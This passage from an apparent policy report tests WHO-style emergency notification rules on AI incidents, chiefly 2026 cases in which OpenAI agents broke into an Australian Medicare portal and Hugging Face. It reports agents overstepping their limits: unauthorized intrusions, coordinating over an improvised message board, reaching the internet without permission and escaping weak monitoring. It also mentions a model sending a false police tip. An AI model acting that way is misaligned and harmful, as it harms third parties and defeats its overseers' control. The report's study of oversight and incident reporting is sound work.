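Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry for AI rather than a reporting deadline. A public authority would maintain the registry, and an independent panel would write scenarios of AI disasters. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts among the plans and suggest improvements. A good plan might earn a company lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that didn't act when the conditions in its plan were met could forfeit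 a bond.

The registry would address a weakness in the WHO's system. When Tedros declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020, most governments waited nearly six weeks before taking concerted action, and none could be sure what the others would do. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate change in which players who did not know the threshold for disaster failed to invest enough to avoid it, even when they wanted to cooperate. Even if companies and governments cannot agree on how likely a disaster is, he hopes they could still tell each other how they would respond to one.

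Plans of this kind can go wrong, as in 2009, when vaccine contracts tied to influenza phase 6 took effect for a much milder pandemic than governments had prepared for. Mengesha accepts that badly set triggers do damage, because false alarms reduce credibility and missed alarms let harm grow. The bond might make this worse, since a company that would lose money by ignoring its trigger has a reason to set it too high. The reviewing authority would need enough expertise to recognize when a company had done so.

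He also argues that countries' real capacity under the Regulations has lagged behind their formal commitments, and the record on core capacities supports this. He therefore thinks work on AI should begin now with a few scenarios, some willing participants and regular exercises.

### Planning under existing law

In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby, a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, doubts that new institutions are necessary. He argues that governments already have the legal tools and only need to agree how and when to use them. He would combine the power to declare an emergency under the Regulations with rapid notification under nuclear accident treaties, the round-the-clock contact points of cybercrime conventions, and agreements that let emergency satellite equipment be deployed quickly. His plan would also have governments name a global coordinator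 within the United Nations.

Truby's definition of an AI emergency resembles Article 1 of the Regulations. It requires an extraordinary event that risks severe harm across borders and "outstrips any single country's capacity to cope". The last condition sets a higher bar than the Regulations do for an international emergency, which need only potentially require a coordinated international response. It is closer to their definition of a pandemic emergency, which depends partly on whether health systems can cope. A body using Truby's definition might therefore have to wait longer than the WHO does to declare an emergency. But Truby would include events in which AI involvement is only suspected, so governments could act before investigators had established the cause. Gomez and colleagues' criteria would benefit from the same rule.

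The Regulations would already cover one kind of AI catastrophe well. If someone used an AI system to make a dangerous pathogen and released it, states would have to report the outbreak, because the Regulations apply whatever the source of a disease. States would not have to report an AI system that disabled payment networks or escaped its developer's control without endangering anyone's health.

SARS partly supports Truby's argument. In 2003 the WHO raised the alarm on a weak legal basis and the Assembly endorsed its actions, but the rules at the time did not require China to report the outbreak. Without a new treaty, a United Nations coordinator could likewise warn the world about a danger it knew of, but it could not require governments to report one.

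Truby goes further in a second op-ed, for *TIME*, about a superintelligent system that escapes human control. According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he wants agreed shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communication and containment. The WHO has no comparable authority. Governments often ignore its advice, and since 2024 Africa CDC has issued its own emergency declarations.

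### One body or several

Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, call for an international AI agency so that a few companies or powerful states do not decide the technology's future. The World Internet Conference, whose report Hall also contributed to, prefers a platform that would coordinate existing agencies under a mandate from the United Nations General Assembly. Mengesha thinks a worldwide agreement is unrealistic while governments distrust each other. He would start with national registries, agreements between pairs of countries, and groups of companies, and make their procedures compatible so that they could join up later.

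The modern form of this debate dates from 2020, when Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp published *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They compared international regimes in other fields and found that a central organisation could be more efficient and have more political power. But it could also be slow and brittle, and it would struggle to attract wide membership if its rules were strict. They concluded that the details of the design mattered most, and that getting stuck with a bad central body could be worse than a scattered system. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expect several overlapping institutions to divide the work of building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting security.

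The best argument for a single owner is that everyone knows whom to tell. In December 2019 all three early signals of the outbreak in Wuhan reached the WHO, which could put them together. With several AI bodies, each might receive part of the evidence and assume that another was handling it. However, a single owner can also hesitate, as the WHO did over Ebola in 2014, and then nobody else has the standing to act. A second body would not help if a few companies held most of the information about a dangerous AI system and shared it with neither body.

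A body with worldwide membership would also include countries that currently have little influence. The World Internet Conference cites a United Nations count in which 118 of the 193 member states had taken no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Truby adds that an AI emergency would not be confined to one alliance. But wide membership tends to weaken the rules. The Regulations bind almost every state but contain no penalties, and when governments amended them in 2024, they did not give the WHO a right to enter countries. A small group that included the United States and China might agree on stricter duties, which would cover most of the important AI companies.

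Those who favor several bodies over one also point to the range of harms that AI can cause. A hacking campaign, an engineered pathogen and psychological harm to chatbot users require different experts, and Mengesha notes that one kind of failure can lead to another. One agency would find it hard to regulate all of this, but it could raise the alarm without doing so. Just as the WHO must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency of reports in that agency's field, an AI body could collect warnings of every kind and leave most of the response to specialists.

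The need for speed can be used to argue both for and against creating a new AI agency. Chesterman and Hall warn that AI is advancing faster than governments can legislate, and say the world should not wait for a catastrophe before building institutions to prevent one. But a new agency would take time to create. Revising the Regulations took ten years, even though the WHO already existed and its members had already agreed how to adopt binding rules. Mengesha argues that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later. A central body could still follow, as long as the early arrangements did not become an excuse to avoid creating one.

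Rivalry between the United States and China is the most serious obstacle to a single body. The Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues that a shared sense of threat may be enough for cooperation, and that states with very different views have already cooperated on infectious disease, the ozone layer and nuclear proliferation. Infectious disease is a fair comparison for sharing warnings, but a weaker one for a body that could halt AI work, because states have never let the WHO order them to stop anything.

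Chatham House (2026) treats the COVID-19 response as a warning and argues for preparing before a crisis to use the opening it creates. The WHO's history supports this advice. SARS pushed governments to finish a revision of the Regulations that they had begun eight years earlier, and they adopted it two years after the outbreak. Governments had no draft of the Pandemic Agreement when COVID-19 began, and they still cannot sign it because they have not agreed on its annex.

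## Applying the Regulations' steps to AI incidents of 2026

The comparison between outbreaks and AI can be tested on two incidents from 2026. In both, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into computers that nobody had told them to enter. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. In June one got into an Australian government website, and in July hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

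This section imagines an AI agency to which states owe the same duties, with the same deadlines, as they owe the WHO. It takes both incidents through the Regulations' steps for an outbreak: detect, assess, notify, verify, declare and recommend. No existing AI agency has the WHO's powers, and the Regulations did not apply to either incident because neither threatened anyone's health.

### Who knew what, and when

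Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI had assigned an agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), the agent broke into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public files.

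OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing an address for members of the public who find security weaknesses. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, saw the email almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national digital intelligence agency, the same day. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September.

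Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September. He said there was no evidence the agent had seen anyone's personal Medicare information, but that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

The Hugging Face attack followed weeks of warning signs inside OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first warning to late May, when one of the company's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. By 4 July the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, and the company opened a security incident the next day. The managers who handled it did not know about the messages. OpenAI restarted its tests, and between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face.

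Hugging Face found the intruder itself and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on 20 July the staff connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

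On 26 August OpenAI published a full account. The same day METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which it produced with Redwood Research, another non-profit. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

### Detecting and assessing

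OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents was the equivalent of disease surveillance in these incidents, and it was weak. Forlini reports that it failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

Up to 54 of the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email passed before the company recorded what had happened. A reporting deadline could not have shortened that part of the delay, because the deadline starts to run only when somebody has something to assess. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a similar case at Anthropic, a rival AI company. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company found out in late September and told the police in early October.

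Once someone has noticed an event, the decision instrument's four questions determine whether a state must notify the WHO. An AI version would need to ask about harm to people or the systems they depend on, not only harm to public health, and about restrictions on AI services instead of travel and trade. The table applies this version to what people knew on three dates.

| Question | OpenAI's crashed service, 5 July | Hugging Face's announcement, 16 July | OpenAI's record of the Medicare breach, 12 August |
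|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | No, an outage inside one company | Yes, an attacker had got into a widely used platform | Probably not, since there was no sign of access to patient records |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Significant risk of international spread? | Not on what the managers knew | Probably, since the attacker was unidentified | Yes, since the agent had already crossed a border |
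| Significant risk of restrictions? | No | Possibly | Possibly |
| Result | Wait and reassess | Notify | Notify, narrowly |

On 5 July, the result would have depended on who at OpenAI answered the questions. The managers dealing with the crash would have answered yes to one. The team that had seen agents reach the internet in late May had grounds for a second yes, because an agent with an internet connection can attack systems in any country. If the two groups had compared what they knew, they would have had the two yes answers that require a notification before the attack on Hugging Face. Governments have the same difficulty when hospitals and ministries do not tell the national focal point what they know.

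A strict assessor could also answer no to the third question in the Medicare case and decide not to notify, because a finished break-in on one server does not spread by itself as disease does. The broader reading seems better here. In late July OpenAI was still finding other accounts that its agents had used without permission, as it reported in updates to OpenAI (2026), so in August nobody could be confident that the Medicare portal was the last case.

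### Notifying

The next table applies the Regulations' limits of 48 hours to assess and 24 hours to notify. It gives the latest permitted date for notifying if states held the duty, as they do for outbreaks, and if OpenAI held it.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| State with the duty | United States, where both companies have their headquarters | Australia, where the portal was, and arguably the United States |
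| State's deadline | 19 July, counting from Hugging Face's announcement | 14 September for Australia, counting from when staff saw the email |
| OpenAI's deadline, if it had the duty | 8 July, counting from the incident it opened on 5 July | 15 August, counting from its own record |
| What OpenAI did | Told Hugging Face on 21 July | Told Australia on 10 September |

If the duty to notify had been on states, the deadlines would have achieved little. The United States could have notified the agency on 19 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Australia's deadline would have fallen 87 days after the breach, and Services Australia would still have missed it by a day. The WHO also waited 87 days for its first official report of SARS.

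If the company had had the duty to notify, the Australian government would have heard 26 days sooner, as long as the agency passed on the warning. The gain could have been much larger in the Hugging Face case, because 8 July was three days before the agents got in. But OpenAI could have sent a notification by then only if its managers had known what their colleagues saw in May.

OpenAI warned Australia by emailing a public inbox at Services Australia. The agency has a security centre that works around the clock, but its staff checked the inbox once a day, and the warning took more than five days to reach the Signals Directorate. A single national contact for AI incidents, like the Regulations' round-the-clock focal points, could have saved most of that time at little cost. The obvious candidate, Australia's AI Safety Institute, learned of the warning nine days after the email.

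### Verifying

Hugging Face's announcement would have been an unofficial report, so the agency would have asked the United States to verify it. The government would have had to answer within 24 hours, and an honest answer would have been that it did not know whose agent was responsible.

If American officials had then asked every large developer to search its records, OpenAI might have found its agents before the alert of 19 July. By then the agents had moved to OpenAI's own network, where they were still active on the 19th, so finding them even two days earlier would have been useful. This is speculative, since the company had missed earlier signs in its own records.

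Confirming OpenAI's account took longer. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at the company under terms it had set. They focused on 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that they also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had investigated. The WHO similarly had to negotiate with China over its study in Wuhan. METR published its report 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents, far sooner than the Wuhan team reported, but did not establish what OpenAI's managers knew and when.

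Services Australia was in a better position because it had its own server's logs, which its staff used to check whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had admitted. A victim can often use such logs to confirm what happened on its own machines, but not to learn why the agent acted as it did.

### Declaring and recommending

The head of the imagined agency would have had to apply the three conditions for an emergency to each event. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an "unprecedented cyber incident", which suggests it was extraordinary. The attack endangered other countries between 11 and 19 July, but nobody then knew who was responsible. By 21 July Hugging Face had contained the intruder and OpenAI had begun shutting down the tests, so governments had little left to coordinate.

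The most likely result is a notification without a declaration, as happened with the MV *Hondius*. The Medicare breach would have been even further from a declaration, since Services Australia rated its impact as low.

The case for declaring an emergency is stronger for the incidents as a group. By September Anthropic and Meta had also reported agents entering other organisations' systems, and Reuters had linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. METR had documented 44 cases of AI agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An agency head could have treated these as one continuing danger that governments needed to tackle together. But companies were searching their records harder after July, so more reports did not necessarily mean more danger.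 It is also unclear when such an emergency would end.

A declaration would have let the agency issue temporary recommendations. The most useful would have been for developers to search past runs for break-ins, tell each victim promptly and keep agents under test away from the internet. In October three American agencies, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published similar guidance. Hoefer reports that the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, find root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. The guidance is voluntary, like the WHO's advice, but it came almost three months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Tedros issued his 2026 recommendations on Ebola a week after the laboratory result.

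### When a company knows first

The Regulations place the duty to notify on states because governments run or supervise most of the systems that detect disease. With AI, the developer holds most of the evidence. The Regulations' nearest tool for this problem is the WHO's power to use unofficial reports, and some AI rules have an equivalent. California's SB 53 lets both companies and the public report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it protects whistleblowers, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025).

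Unofficial reports would have alerted an AI agency to the Hugging Face attack, because the victim noticed it and announced it. They would probably not have revealed the Medicare portal incident, because for twelve weeks OpenAI's staff were the only people likely to know about it. An AI agency would therefore need national laws that require companies to report incidents, much as Annex 1 expects a clinic to tell the health authorities about unusual deaths.

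The victim may also want to keep an incident quiet. On 18 September the security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach "without mutual agreement". A government may reasonably want to repair a system before other attackers learn about the weakness. Article 11 allows for this by letting the WHO warn other governments in confidence.

### When the source is a powerful state

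OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American companies, so the duty to notify would often fall on the United States. The Regulations offer little recourse if a powerful government refuses to notify. Under a rule like Article 9, which covers risks abroad, Australia could have warned other governments about OpenAI's agents without American consent, but only after receiving OpenAI's email.

A powerful home state can also be an advantage, because it has authority over the company. California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable and asking a court to impose penalties and change the company's practices. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of failing to give detailed information on dozens of other incidents. A court can order a company to produce records, which the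 WHO could not do in Wuhan. Other countries benefit only if the American authorities share what they find.

### When no laboratory can identify the cause

A properly equipped laboratory in any country can identify a virus from a patient's sample, as South Africa did with the hantavirus from the *Hondius*. An AI system leaves no comparable sample with its victim. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but learned whose agent it was only when OpenAI came forward.

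The closest provision in the Regulations is Article 6, which requires a state to keep sending laboratory results after it notifies. For AI, this would mean providing records of what the agents did and access to the model. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and barred its researchers from using it. This was a sensible precaution, but it also prevented outsiders from examining the model. METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

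Even with full access, explaining an agent's behaviour is harder than sequencing a genome. METR used other AI models to help read the agents' records. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that these models were "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

### When harm spreads in hours

At Hugging Face, one agent found a way in, and hundreds of agents were using it within hours. The Regulations give a state three days in total to assess an urgent report and notify the WHO. The main attack lasted about that long, so a government could have met both deadlines and sent its notification only as the attack ended.

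The Regulations have shortcuts, such as requiring countries to report certain diseases after a single case. But Tedros still needed two days to declare the 2026 Ebola emergency, even without waiting for a committee. For an attack that takes hours, companies need monitoring that stops an agent at once. They also need agreed responses, such as those Mengesha would have them file in advance, that they can carry out without waiting for an international official.

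Deadlines of a day or two would still have been short enough to help in both incidents, because speed was not the main problem in either. The attack on Hugging Face came about six weeks after the first warning inside OpenAI, and OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about a breach it had already recorded.

### What existing rules would have caught

Governments already require some reports of AI incidents, but they do not agree on what counts as one. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The paper includes near misses among incidents, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

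The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They must also send updates every four weeks, submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, and check the media and research papers for incidents they have missed. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, points out that the European rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn.

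California gives developers up to 15 days to report a critical safety incident. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". According to Mission Local, the law covers a limited set of incidents that happen outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test. New York's RAISE Act has a shorter limit of 72 hours, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but does not take effect until January 2027.

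Illinois passed a law in July that requires incident reports and an annual outside audit (Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*). An audit might have found OpenAI's weak monitoring before any agent escaped, but only if it took place at the right time and covered internal tests.

The United States has no general federal law on reporting AI incidents. In June Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, introduced a bill that would give developers seven days to report incidents to the Department of Commerce, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Reportable incidents would include a model's attempts to evade human oversight. The department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure,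 members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also covers reporting.

In October a new White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. The federal guidance that followed defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent compromises its operator's controls by taking significant actions without instruction, even if no one outside the company is harmed. A national rule requiring disclosure within 24 hours would make the task force's demand more precise.

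| Rule | Deadline or status | Hugging Face attack | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | 2 to 15 days | Yes, and OpenAI notified | Unclear, since no serious harm is known |
| California's SB 53 | Up to 15 days | No, according to state officials | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from 2027 | Not yet in force | Not yet in force |
| Federal guidance | Voluntary | Yes, probably from late May | Yes |
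| Moran's bill | 7 days, proposed | Probably, from late May | Probably, by 19 August |
| A 24-hour rule for serious harm only | Hypothetical | By 21 July, when OpenAI disclosed it anyway | Probably not |
| A 24-hour rule that includes near misses | Hypothetical | Before June | By 13 August |

The last two rows suggest that the range of events a rule covers matters more than its deadline. A 24-hour reporting deadline that applied only to serious harm would have added almost nothing in either case. A seven-day deadline that covered agents escaping their controls during tests could have involved officials more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The seven-day rule would also produce many reports of minor events, and officials would need the staff to sort them.

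GovAI recommends covering near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. In August OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

Companies may still hold back what they know. Hoefer points out that a candid report would be as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to people trying to prevent the next incident, and the suit against OpenAI illustrates this danger. States have a similar reason not to report outbreaks, because they can lose trade. The California Legislature exempted incident reports from public-records requests, and GovAI proposes trials of legal protection for companies that report early. Such protection may encourage reports, but if they stay confidential between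 a company and its own regulator, a victim abroad could remain uninformed. Under the American state laws and Moran's bill, the required reports go to American officials, so the rules would also need to make someone responsible for telling foreign governments such as Australia's.
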